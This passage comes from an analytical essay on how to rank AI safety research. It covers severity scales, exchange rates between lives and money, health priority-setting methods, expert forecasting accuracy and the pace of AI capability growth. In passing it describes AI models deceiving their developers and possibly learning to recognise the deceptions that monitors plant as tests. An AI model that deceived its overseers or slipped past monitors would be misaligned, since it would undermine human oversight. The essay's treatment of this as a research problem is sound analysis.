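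A difference of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose a funder has to choose between an idea that would avert 100 deaths and one that would avert a $1 billion loss. If a life is valued at $100 million, averting the deaths is worth $10 billion, ten times as much as averting the loss. At $100,000 a life, it is worth only $10 million, a hundredth as much. The ideas tie at $10 million a life, which is close to the value US government agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent.

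The exchange rate does not always matter, however. If *r* is the dollar value of a life, an idea that averts *D* deaths and *M* dollars of loss is worth *rD* + *M*. An idea that averts more deaths and more financial loss than another ranks higher at any positive value of *r*. When one idea averts more deaths and the other averts more financial loss, the ranking may still be the same at every reasonable rate. For example, averting a million deaths is worth more than averting a $1 billion loss as long as a life is worth more than $1,000. The first premise is therefore too strong. Scorers need an agreed unit only when the ranking changes within the range of rates that people would accept. AI safety may involve many such comparisons, because nobody knows *D* or *M* to within a factor of ten.

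The "or" in O'Brien and colleagues' threshold means only that either loss is enough to count as severe, not that a life is worth $100 million. Similarly, a hospital may admit anyone with a suspected stroke or a broken hip without judging the two equally bad. O'Brien and colleagues explain that they wanted concrete thresholds that experts from different backgrounds could understand. They compare this with American nuclear regulation, which includes numerical goals for the risk of death from reactor accidents. The comparison is a good reason to use numbers, but it doesn't show how to weigh deaths against financial losses, because the nuclear goals concern only deaths.

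Saeri and colleagues' severity scale has five levels of harm, which count as 1 to 5 points. Experts divided their probabilities for each risk among the levels, and the points were averaged to give the risk's severity. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss each count as 5 points, so they are equal in the ranking. The table shows the three levels that include deaths. Its last column gives the financial loss divided by the number of deaths at the lower and upper edges of each level, assuming "severe" starts at 100 deaths.

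| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Implied dollars per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (3) | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | About $1 million at both edges |
| Severe (4) | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 million, falling to $10,000 |
| Catastrophic (5) | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | $100,000 at the lower edge |

Nobody chose the prices that the scale implies for a life. Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from two earlier frameworks and at first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion. During pilot tests they decided this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and raised it to $100 billion. The change left a gap between severe and catastrophic losses, and a $50 billion loss now falls into it. The change also raised the implied price of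 a life at the catastrophic threshold from $10,000 to $100,000, although nobody had changed their mind about what a life is worth.

The levels are also very wide. The 100 deaths and the $10 billion that O'Brien and colleagues list together are at opposite ends of the severe level. The funder's two ideas, averting 100 deaths or averting a $1 billion loss, would tie on this scale because both harms are severe. A tie is arguably better than a confident ranking based on an arbitrary price, but it doesn't help the funder choose between the two ideas.

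The pilot tests also raise a problem for O'Brien and colleagues' survey. If some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, they may count as severe harm under the survey's definition, which does not specify whether the loss must come from a single event or can build up over a year. A respondent who counted yearly totals would see research on everyday cybercrime as reducing a severe harm that is already happening. Another who had single disasters in mind might rate the same research much lower, even if both agreed on all the facts about cybercrime.

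### From 101 deaths to extinction

A threshold also does not measure how far a harm exceeds it. An accident that kills 101 people and a pandemic that kills everyone both count as severe harms under O'Brien and colleagues' definition.

Suppose that research on medical software would cut the chance of an accident with 101 deaths from 10% to 5%, and that research on engineered pathogens would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. Applied literally, the definition favors the software research, because it lowers the chance of severe harm by five percentage points and the pathogen research lowers it by only half a point. But the software research would prevent about five expected deaths, and the pathogen research 40 million.

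Respondents probably didn't apply the definition so literally. Many AI safety specialists think about disasters that would kill far more than 100 people, and they may have rated the areas with those in mind. That would make the ratings more sensible but harder to interpret, because each respondent would have used their own unrecorded threshold.

Saeri and colleagues' five levels partly solve this problem. They let an expert distinguish 50 deaths from 50,000, but the top level, catastrophic, covers both "more than a million deaths" and "an existential threat to humanity", so a disaster that kills 2 million people gets the same 5 points as one that kills 8 billion.

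Averaging the scores also distorts comparisons, because each step up the scale adds one point while the number of deaths can grow a thousandfold or more. A risk that is certain to kill 10,000 people scores 4 (severe). Another risk has an even chance of killing 50 people (3 points) or 2 million (5 points), so its expected severity is also 4. The second risk kills about a million people on average, a hundred times as many as the first. The scale therefore fails to measure expected harm even when every harm is a death and no exchange rate is needed.

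Dangerous capabilities and false information had almost the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 12.8% for false information. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap in expert opinion could be small. But if the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm, a funder should pay more attention to the chance of catastrophe than to mean severity.

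### Harms that fit the scale badly

Saeri and colleagues' scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy, civil rights, democratic norms and the environment. These harms are harder to compare than deaths and financial losses, but experts had to treat all the examples at each level as comparable. Systematic voter suppression is at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and extinction of a species is at the same level as up to a million human deaths. Many conservationists would welcome such a high ranking for extinction, but many other people would find it absurd.

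Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to voter suppression, and they don't claim to know. They acknowledge that the examples at the same level of their scale may be unequal. Authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, is at the catastrophic level with a million deaths, but they suggest it might belong closer to 100 million. They also think some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easiest to quantify. Two experts who gave the same rating could then have been measuring different things. The team tried the scale on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they used it, and adjusted the thresholds in response. Testing with six people can identify confusing wording but can't settle how bad a dictatorship is compared with a pandemic.

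The Delphi study's final question gives a rough idea of what the scale missed. All the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by this measure, but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things that the scale does not fully capture. They also mention salience as a possible explanation. The two rankings came from different groups, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. The gap is still large enough that a funder who used only the severity ranking might neglect a risk that many of the experts worry about.

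Possible harm to AI systems was the hardest to fit into the study's areas of harm. The 24 risks included AI welfare, the concern that people might mistreat AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten areas of harm covered AI systems as possible victims, so the organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. They think the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

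Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) count only human health. Health researchers rarely notice this limitation, because nobody expects a priority-setting exercise on childhood pneumonia to cover animal welfare. AI safety researchers disagree about whose interests should count, so they will be taking a side in that disagreement whichever measure they adopt.

### How often health researchers use their own unit

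Defenders of the borrowed methods can reply that health researchers rarely rely on DALYs when they rank research. In CHNRI, Rudan allows organisers to describe the burden of a disease in DALYs "or in some other way". Scorers then answer only yes or no, so an idea that would avert 10,000 DALYs can get the same score as one that would avert 10 million. O'Brien and colleagues used a five-point scale, which records slightly more detail than CHNRI's yes-or-no answers.

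*Approaches to prioritising primary health research* (Fadlallah, Daher and colleagues) compared 25 approaches, fewer than half of which listed health burden as a criterion. Fifteen proposed a list of criteria, and burden appeared in 12 of those lists, more often than any other criterion. The other ten had no list. One approach uses disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) directly, but Fadlallah and colleagues note that its clinical focus leaves out research on health systems. The developers of another approach deliberately left out a criterion for specific diseases because they thought it would draw attention to illnesses instead of the risk factors that lead to them.

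"Burden" also means different things in different exercises. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) found that 67% of the reports it reviewed used criteria of some kind. Its examples of burden criteria include the magnitude of the problem, the severity of the outcome, and the number of people who would benefit from the research. These criteria can produce opposite rankings. In rich countries, the common cold ranks far above rabies by number of people affected but far below it by severity.

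Many exercises have no explicit measure. *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes*, an overview of reviews, cites a study by Terry and colleagues of research priorities at the World Health Organization. The study found that almost 70% of those priorities came from processes that did not use additional criteria, such as health impact, feasibility or cost, to rank them. The James Lind Alliance also has no set criteria, so it does not need DALYs.

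Health researchers can rank research without calculating DALYs, but most of these exercises concern a single disease or group of patients. When a James Lind Alliance partnership compares two questions about asthma, the harms are similar enough that participants can weigh them without a formal unit. CHNRI organisers also choose a health problem first. For example, the World Health Organization's five exercises on child deaths were in line with a United Nations goal of cutting child mortality by two-thirds. Researchers had already counted the deaths, and the count determined which exercises took place.

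*Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities*, a paper on drug treatment for chronic lung disease, notes that the right approach depends partly on whether a funder is ranking whole diseases or research questions within one disease. Subjective methods are probably the most common. But some funders, such as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sometimes start from disease burden and ask for proposals on particular diseases. This shared measure of burden helps them divide money between diseases, and expert opinion can then help them choose between projects on each disease.

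The AI surveys ask experts to compare different kinds of harm and rank the research on each kind at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes tests for help with biological weapons, defences against the theft of a model, and methods for handling conflicts between values, all rated against one definition of severe harm. Nobody had first divided the budget between kinds of harm. This differs from priority-setting in health, even though CHNRI scorers answer yes or no.

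The lack of a shared measure of harm is most serious for a ranking that covers every risk and is meant to forecast which research would prevent the most harm. Such a ranking fails wherever the order depends on a disputed judgment about how to weigh one kind of harm against another. The problem is much less serious within a single risk. An exercise on AI-assisted biological attacks could measure harm in deaths, and an exercise on fraud could measure it in money lost. A survey across all risks can still be a useful record of opinion, but it is a weaker one because respondents who agree on the facts may give different ratings if they value the harms differently.

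Conservation has no single unit of harm either. Conservationists count species, individual animals and hectares of habitat, and these measures often conflict. The money that would save a rare snail on one island might instead restore a large wetland full of common birds. The hundred-question exercises avoid this conflict by leaving their lists unranked. They show that experts can agree on a list without a common measure of harm, but not that a ranking would work without one.

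### Units proposed for AI safety

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, has used a unit called the quality-adjusted research year to compare programmes that bring people into the field. The unit is a year of one researcher's work, adjusted for factors such as the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. This is a sensible way to compare a summer course with a workshop when both produce the same sort of researcher. But it measures work done, and a funder choosing between topics wants to know how much harm the work would prevent.

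Using research years weighted by relevance to rank programmes on different topics is circular, because somebody must first choose the relevance figures, which the ranking was supposed to provide. Suppose that one programme would produce ten research years on fraud and another would produce five on biological weapons. If both topics have a relevance of 1, the fraud programme ranks higher, with ten weighted years against five. If biological weapons instead have a relevance of 3, the biological weapons programme ranks higher, with fifteen against ten.

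Another proposal is to measure how much each project would reduce existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to flourish. The reduction is often given in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Unlike research years, this measures an outcome. It also avoids treating 101 deaths like extinction, but only because it leaves out the 101 deaths, along with nearly all fraud. Someone who thinks extinction is so bad that nothing else matters much will accept that omission, but a government that has to answer to fraud victims probably won't.

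Reduction in extinction risk is also hard to use as a measure. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and they note that specialists often give much higher figures for extreme outcomes than the best general forecasters do. A project that removes a hundredth of the risk is worth 3 basis points if the risk is 3%, but 30 if it is 30%. The total doesn't affect how two projects that address the same danger rank against each other. But a comparison between research on biological weapons and research on loss of control depends on how much of the total comes from each, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate those shares.

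The risk reductions from separate projects also can't simply be added together. If two projects would each halve a 10% risk, the one a funder counts first reduces it by 5 percentage points and the other by only 2.5. The projects are equally good, so the funder would have to judge them as a pair, but CHNRI and the AI surveys score every item separately.

Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on examples for each level of a severity scale. Health researchers arrived at disability weights in a similar way, by asking many people to compare one condition with another. The Delphi study could fix the most obvious mismatches, such as the position of authoritarian lock-in, and surveys that used the same scale would at least be comparable.

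AI experts would be an odd choice for the panel, however. They may know more than others about how likely an AI-assisted attack is, but they have no special knowledge of how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy. It would make more sense to divide the work as Rudan prefers in health, where patients and the public weight the criteria and experts score the ideas. Members of the public could compare the harms, and specialists could estimate how likely each harm is and how much a project would reduce it. If the public is as divided as philosophers are about the value of future generations, organisers would have to score the ideas under more than one exchange rate.

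## A field that does not agree on its problems or its standards

A panel that agreed on how bad every harm is could still be unable to rank research. CHNRI scorers also judge whether researchers could answer a question, and their scores are comparable only if they agree on what would count as an answer. Many AI safety researchers doubt that their colleagues would agree on that, and call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have shared basic concepts, methods and standards for when a problem is solved.

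### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. One of his examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of rebound. Others thought both were fundamental, and still others were mainly interested in how electricity ran along conductors. Benjamin Franklin's theory won most of them over, largely because it could explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. After that, researchers could stop arguing about the basics and work on more detailed problems.

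In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, who study how scientists judge research proposals, describe a paradigm as agreement on what to observe, which questions are worth asking, which methods to use, and what a legitimate answer might look like. Scorers need that last kind of agreement when they rate answerability.

A field can be young, interdisciplinary or contested without being pre-paradigmatic. In early 2020, research on COVID-19 was a few months old, but researchers already agreed on how to test a vaccine. Conservation combines ecology with economics and law, which have their own standards. Doctors argued for years about whether hormone therapy protects women's hearts after menopause, but most accepted that a large randomised trial could settle the question.

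*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer on the work of a research group called Dovetail, notes that people often apply this term to AI alignment in general and to agent foundations, the theory of systems that pursue goals. Researchers in these areas have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although according to the explainer they broadly agree on which problems need a paradigm. Others in the field think the label is overused. Some doubt that Kuhn's account of paradigms holds much beyond his own examples, and would rather compare AI safety to a complex engineering project such as the Apollo programme. But Apollo's engineers knew exactly what counted as success, which was landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back alive. Others would exempt some areas from the label, such as interpretability, where researchers can test their ideas on working models.

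### Why answerability needs a shared standard

Put as an argument, the objection to scoring research in such a field is:

1. An average answerability score reports a shared judgement only if scorers agree on what would count as an answer.
2. AI safety researchers do not agree on that.
3. Organisers cannot realistically create this agreement or manage without it.
4. So an average answerability score in AI safety does not report a shared judgement.

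Suppose three scorers consider whether researchers could find out if a model is deceiving its developers. The first would accept a test that catches most of the deception researchers have planted in a model. The second wants an explanation of what happens inside the network when it deceives someone. The third wants a mathematical proof that the model will never deceive anyone. All three expect the next five years to produce good tests, a partial explanation and no proof. They therefore enter 1, 0.5 and 0, and the idea scores 50.

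Three undecided scorers who shared a standard would each enter 0.5, and the idea would also score 50. A funder would naturally take a 50 to mean that the experts are unsure, even when they have no doubts about the research and disagree only about what counts as success.

The five-point scale that O'Brien and colleagues used has the same problem. The ratings 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and the ratings 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 both have a mean of 3.4, but their variances, which measure how far the ratings spread around the mean, are 4.8 and 0.3. A funder who sees only the mean can't tell whether raters disagree sharply about an area or all rate it near the middle.

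Twelve survey respondents rated the importance of building verifiable AI architectures, systems designed so that researchers can prove they will behave safely. O'Brien and colleagues report a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63, and only two combinations of twelve ratings fit those figures. Either seven people gave a 5, two gave a 4, one gave a 2 and two gave a 1, or eight gave a 5, three gave a 2 and one gave a 1. The mean is just below 4, the rating for "agree", but at most two people chose 4 and nobody chose 3.

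The variance does not show why people disagreed. They may have disagreed about facts, such as whether a proof about a simplified model of the world would hold in the real one, or about standards, such as whether safety requires proof. A low variance does not prove that people share a standard either, because they can give the same rating for different reasons.

### Where the survey's respondents agreed

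O'Brien and colleagues measure agreement among respondents by averaging the variances for importance and tractability. The table shows the five areas where respondents agreed most and the five where they agreed least.

| Closest agreement | Variance | Widest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 2.80 |
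| Security of systems with many agents | 0.34 | Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | Making hardware tamper-proof | 1.95 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts agree about evaluation, monitoring and detection, and disagree most about how to implement safety mechanisms. This fits most of the table. Feature and circuit analysis is an exception because it is a way of studying what a network's parts represent and how they interact, not a safety mechanism.

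Part of the agreement comes from the scale itself, since ratings that average near 5 cannot vary much. The importance ratings for detecting hidden capabilities averaged 4.38, so their variance could be at most about 2.25. For verifiable architectures, the limit was about 3.45. The actual variances were 0.38 and 2.63, or 17% and 76% of those limits, so most of the difference in agreement is real.

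The three lowest-ranked areas were all in the theory of deep learning: the geometry of the errors that training tries to reduce, the hidden biases of training algorithms, and double descent, in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. Only three people rated each of these areas, and even the top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

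The high scores for evaluation and monitoring might reflect real merit, or a preference for work whose success is easy to see. The tractability statement gives some reason to suspect such a preference, because respondents had to judge whether more money would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Tests and monitors produce numbers almost by definition, but a theorist who clears up a confused concept may have nothing to measure for years. A respondent could therefore expect great progress in theory and still disagree with the statement.

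The wording of the tractability statement does not fully explain theory's low scores, because theory also lost points on importance, and the importance statement did not mention measurement. Double descent scored 3.33 on tractability and 2.00 on importance. Research on the limits of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, scored 3.67 on tractability and 2.33 on importance. The few people who rated these areas were judging their merit, rightly or wrongly. They thought that researchers could make some progress but that it would do little to prevent severe harm.

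Theory that is directly about safety shows the opposite pattern. Formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) scored 3.82 on importance and 3.09 on tractability, and decision theory scored 3.70 and 3.20. The word "measurable" could have made a difference here, because a tractability score of 4 would have moved formal verification from 54th place into the top 30. The published results don't show how much of its low tractability score came from the wording and how much from doubts about whether $10 million would help.

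The 16 research directions that respondents added are weaker evidence that the field is unsettled, because any list of 105 research areas, including one on pneumonia, would miss some. But nobody scored these additions, so we cannot tell from the ranking whether they were minor gaps or areas that a different group of researchers would have put first.

### Seventeen specialists, and several versions of each question

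Interviews can reveal differences in how people interpret a question, which a survey hides when its organisers average the ratings. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and found that they were often answering questions that were "subtly different from each other". When asked about the first human-level AI, some rejected the definition and talked about something else. Some took "existential catastrophe" to mean an AI takeover, while others had permanent damage to society in mind.

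The specialists also disagreed about the danger. Seven at least partly accepted the scenario in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. One was more worried about extreme inequality, and another about a breakdown of trust in institutions such as banks and courts. Seven wanted regulation, while two others said they weren't enthusiastic. The specialists also named many past mistakes of the AI safety movement, from too much theoretical argument to too little interest in policy, but did not agree on which mattered most. These disagreements make it harder to accept that the field broadly agrees on its problems and lacks only the methods to solve them.

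Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Even its supporters valued it for different reasons. Neel Nanda put it in the "big if true" category, as uncertain but potentially very valuable. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because no other method could completely rule out that a model was deceiving people. Someone who needs deception to be completely ruled out will score many other kinds of research as inadequate, while someone who would accept a large reduction in risk will not.

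The field is probably less divided than it appears in these interviews. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and asked about grand strategy, where agreement is hard to find in any field. The wording of the questions also changed as the interviews went on. On the other hand, McLean could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several respondents criticised, so an important set of views was missing. The counts include only people who raised a subject, so where seven were in favour, the other ten were not necessarily against.

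### Can experts foresee which research will succeed?

Even if scorers share the same standards, their forecasts are useful only if they can tell in advance which projects will meet those standards. The best evidence on whether they can comes from outside AI safety.

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They gave 142 of its researchers 15 short proposals each, chosen at random from 150 on diseases of the hormone system. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard subject terms, and the team measured its novelty as the share of pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

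A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of the proposals got lower scores, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the author's publication record. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told *Times Higher Education* that evaluators "systematically misconstrued ideas that were outside their established paradigms".

More scorers would not solve this problem, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share. The scores for highly novel proposals were no more spread out than those for other proposals, so a funder who looked for disagreement would have seen no sign of the error.

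Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored about one point lower than the most distant ones. When the team ranked the 150 proposals using only the score from the evaluator closest in expertise to each one, the proposals moved by an average of 32 places.

But Boudreau and colleagues never observed the proposals' true quality. Highly novel research may fail more often, in which case the evaluators were right to mark it down. The experiment shows that experts rate novel ideas lower, and the team's view that this is a mistake is plausible but unproven.

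Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had already rated all the ideas before anyone carried them out. The team randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

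On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI system's ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas. These results are weak evidence about current AI systems, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human ideas are more relevant to priority setting. Their average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, which might suggest that the reviewers had judged the ideas well.

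For a ranking, however, it matters whether the ideas that looked best on paper also turned out best. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after it was carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the AI system's, where 1 means perfect foresight and 0 means none. Correlations across all the measures ranged from −0.39 to 0.21. The reviewers were roughly right about the average human idea but had almost no success in telling the good ones from the bad.

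This result is uncertain because it rests on only 19 human ideas, so a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different people reviewed the ideas before and after, and reviewers disagree enough that this alone would lower the correlation. The final scores also measure reviewers' opinions of a four-page paper, not whether the work proved useful.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, they often assumed a method would work and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed weak comparisons with older methods, high computing costs and disappointing results. CHNRI scorers face a similar temptation to assume success when they judge how much good an answer would do before anyone has found it.

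Both studies concern fields with shared standards. Medical researchers broadly agree on what a good study is, and researchers who work on prompting compare methods on common tests. Success is therefore hard to predict in health too, so this difficulty alone doesn't show that CHNRI suits health better than AI safety. A lack of standards could make prediction harder, because people can't learn from past predictions if they never agree on which projects succeeded. It could also change the bias against novelty. When a field has several camps, an idea that seems strange to one may be familiar to another, so the bias may produce widely spread scores instead of uniformly low ones. An idea that is strange to every camp would probably score as badly as it would in medicine.

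### When an interpretability team changed its aim

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best-known in the field, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models are thinking. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments can show whether a method helps.

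These changes don't prove that the six specialists who favoured mechanistic interpretability backed the wrong research, because the reasons Lindsey gives for them have little to do with whether the old aim was good. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigating. A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult too, but nobody knows what another ten years of work on it would have produced.

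The episode is better evidence about standards. Suppose that in 2023 a scorer had to judge whether researchers could find out what happens inside a large model. "No" would have been a reasonable answer if that meant fully describing the model's mechanisms, and "yes" if it meant learning enough to catch some kinds of bad behaviour. The Anthropic team changed which of these questions it was trying to answer, which is more than learning that one answer was more accurate than the other. A score from 2023 would not show which question the scorer had in mind.

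The survey by O'Brien and colleagues favoured roughly the direction that both companies' teams later took. In early 2025, its respondents ranked the validation and application of interpretability methods 13th, with some of the closest agreement in the survey. Feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to the old aim, ranked 60th, and respondents disagreed sharply about it. They may have seen where the field was going, or they and the teams may have come to share a preference for quick, visible results. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a change in what researchers do doesn't prove that the new work is more valuable.

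### What organisers can do about it

Defenders of CHNRI can point out that it already allows for uncertain research. Its grid of research types includes discovery research, its stated context covers the funder's attitude to risk, and Rudan lists novelty among the criteria organisers might add. Some recent exercises score each idea on its "potential for a paradigm shift".

These options help with research that is unlikely to succeed but would be valuable if it did. They help less in a field whose members disagree about what success is. An entirely new pneumonia vaccine is unlikely to succeed, but everyone would accept that it worked if fewer children fell ill. A criterion for paradigm shifts is also poorly suited to a field that has no paradigm. It would have little influence too, since 50 extra points on one criterion out of five would add only 10 to an idea's overall score. And if the scorers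 are biased against very novel ideas, they may well mark them down on the new criterion.

A better reply is that the second premise of the argument is no longer true of the whole field. McLean finished interviewing in early 2024. The survey a year later found close agreement on several kinds of evaluation and monitoring, and interpretability teams at two rival companies have since adopted similar practical aims. Researchers can now run experiments on capable models instead of arguing about hypothetical ones, and this has very likely produced some common standards.

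But the agreement is mostly about how to detect and measure dangers. Researchers can accept the same test for deception and still disagree about whether a model that passes it is safe. This may be why the survey's respondents agreed about monitoring but were divided over verifiable architectures. No result in AI safety has yet persuaded most of the rival camps to build on the same foundation, as Franklin's theory did in the study of electricity.

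Organisers can also supply a standard by writing it into the question. For example, they could ask whether researchers could, within two years, build a monitor that catches 90% of planted deceptions and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest answers, rather than whether researchers could detect deception. A scorer who thinks that only a proof would make a model safe can still answer this question, and the average would then represent a shared judgement. The third premise therefore fails wherever organisers can write such a question. Health researchers similarly agree on a trial's outcome measure before it starts.

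The lack of a paradigm weakens a ranking of research on evaluation or monitoring, but careful wording can fix much of the problem. It prevents organisers from ranking the whole field by answerability in a single list, because they cannot write a comparable question for research whose purpose is to find the right concepts. Nobody can specify in advance what a good theory of goal-directed systems would look like, since that is part of what theorists are trying to discover. If organisers require a measurable outcome for every idea, this research will rank low or be left out, and that result will look like a finding about the research when it reflects the standard they chose.

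## Capabilities that change faster than a priority list

Even a well-worded research question can go out of date. A monitor that catches 90% of planted deceptions is useful while models deceive clumsily, but much less useful once they can tell which deceptions researchers planted. Organisers take months to produce a ranking, funders take months more to act on it, and AI systems keep improving throughout. Critics can therefore argue that a ranking of AI safety research is out of date before it influences any funding.

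That conclusion holds only if AI is improving quickly, new capabilities change which research is most worth funding, and organisers can't work faster or update their lists. It is easy to show the first and then assume the other two.

### How long an exercise takes

O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts on their list of research areas in late October 2024, ran their survey from 21 December to 4 March 2025, and published in May, about seven months after the first consultations. A month into the survey, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such models had already created safety problems their survey did not cover.

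The Delphi study took longer. Saeri and colleagues ran its three rounds from September to November 2025 and published in June 2026, when the first ratings were nine months old. About seven of those months passed between the last round and publication.

These exercises are quick by the standards of health research. A James Lind Alliance partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months. CHNRI has no fixed timetable, but its experts work alone and by e-mail, so organisers can finish within months if people answer promptly. The British biosecurity exercise held its workshop in July 2019 and published its 80 questions in 2021.

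A list also stays in use after it is published. Suppose a foundation read the AI survey in May 2025, took six months to choose projects, and paid for two years of work. In November 2027 it would still be funding work from a list the organisers had settled three years earlier.

### Counting the doublings

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a 50% chance of success. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The number of times the horizon doubles during a priority-setting exercise is the length of the exercise divided by the doubling time.

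METR (2026) put the doubling time at around 7 months for 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies both rates.

| Period | Months | Doublings at the older rate | Doublings at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI survey, first consultations to publication | 7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
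| Delphi study, first round to publication | 9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Typical James Lind Alliance partnership | 15 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Two-year research grant | 24 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

At the newer rate, the length of tasks AI agents could handle grew almost sixfold between when Saeri and colleagues' experts first answered and when the paper was published. Over a two-year grant, it would grow a hundredfold.

These figures are rough. METR notes that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The test has also become outdated. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

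The pace may have increased since then. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8, and a nine-month exercise would span five doublings. This calculation is only an illustration, because METR based its estimate on benchmark scores, not time horizons.

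The estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A priority list that would have stayed useful for two years at the earlier pace would now last about one year on METR's main estimate, 22 months at the low end of the range and 8 months at the high end. An organiser could reasonably plan for any of these.

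### Whether priorities change when capabilities do

None of this shows that a ranking becomes wrong, because faster progress could make every danger more serious without changing their order. Doubling the importance of all 105 research areas, for example, would leave a funder with the same first choice. The ranking becomes wrong only if progress makes some research more valuable relative to the rest.

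One test is to compare the two versions of the *Singapore Consensus*, written about a year apart. The table matches the 13 section headings of the 2025 version with their closest counterparts in the 2026 version.

| 2025 heading | Closest counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audit techniques and benchmarks | System evaluations |
| Downstream impact assessment and forecasting | Downstream impact assessment, risk analysis and prediction |
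| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Same heading |
| System safety assessment | Same heading |
| Metrology (the science of measurement) | No heading of its own |
| Dangerous capability and propensity assessment | Part of system evaluations |
| Loss-of-control risk assessment | Same heading |
| Specification and validation | Same heading |
| Design and implementation | Same heading |
| Verification | Same heading |
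| AI system monitoring | Control, monitoring and intervention |
| AI ecosystem monitoring | Same heading, moved to societal resilience |
| Societal resilience research | Incident response and resilience |

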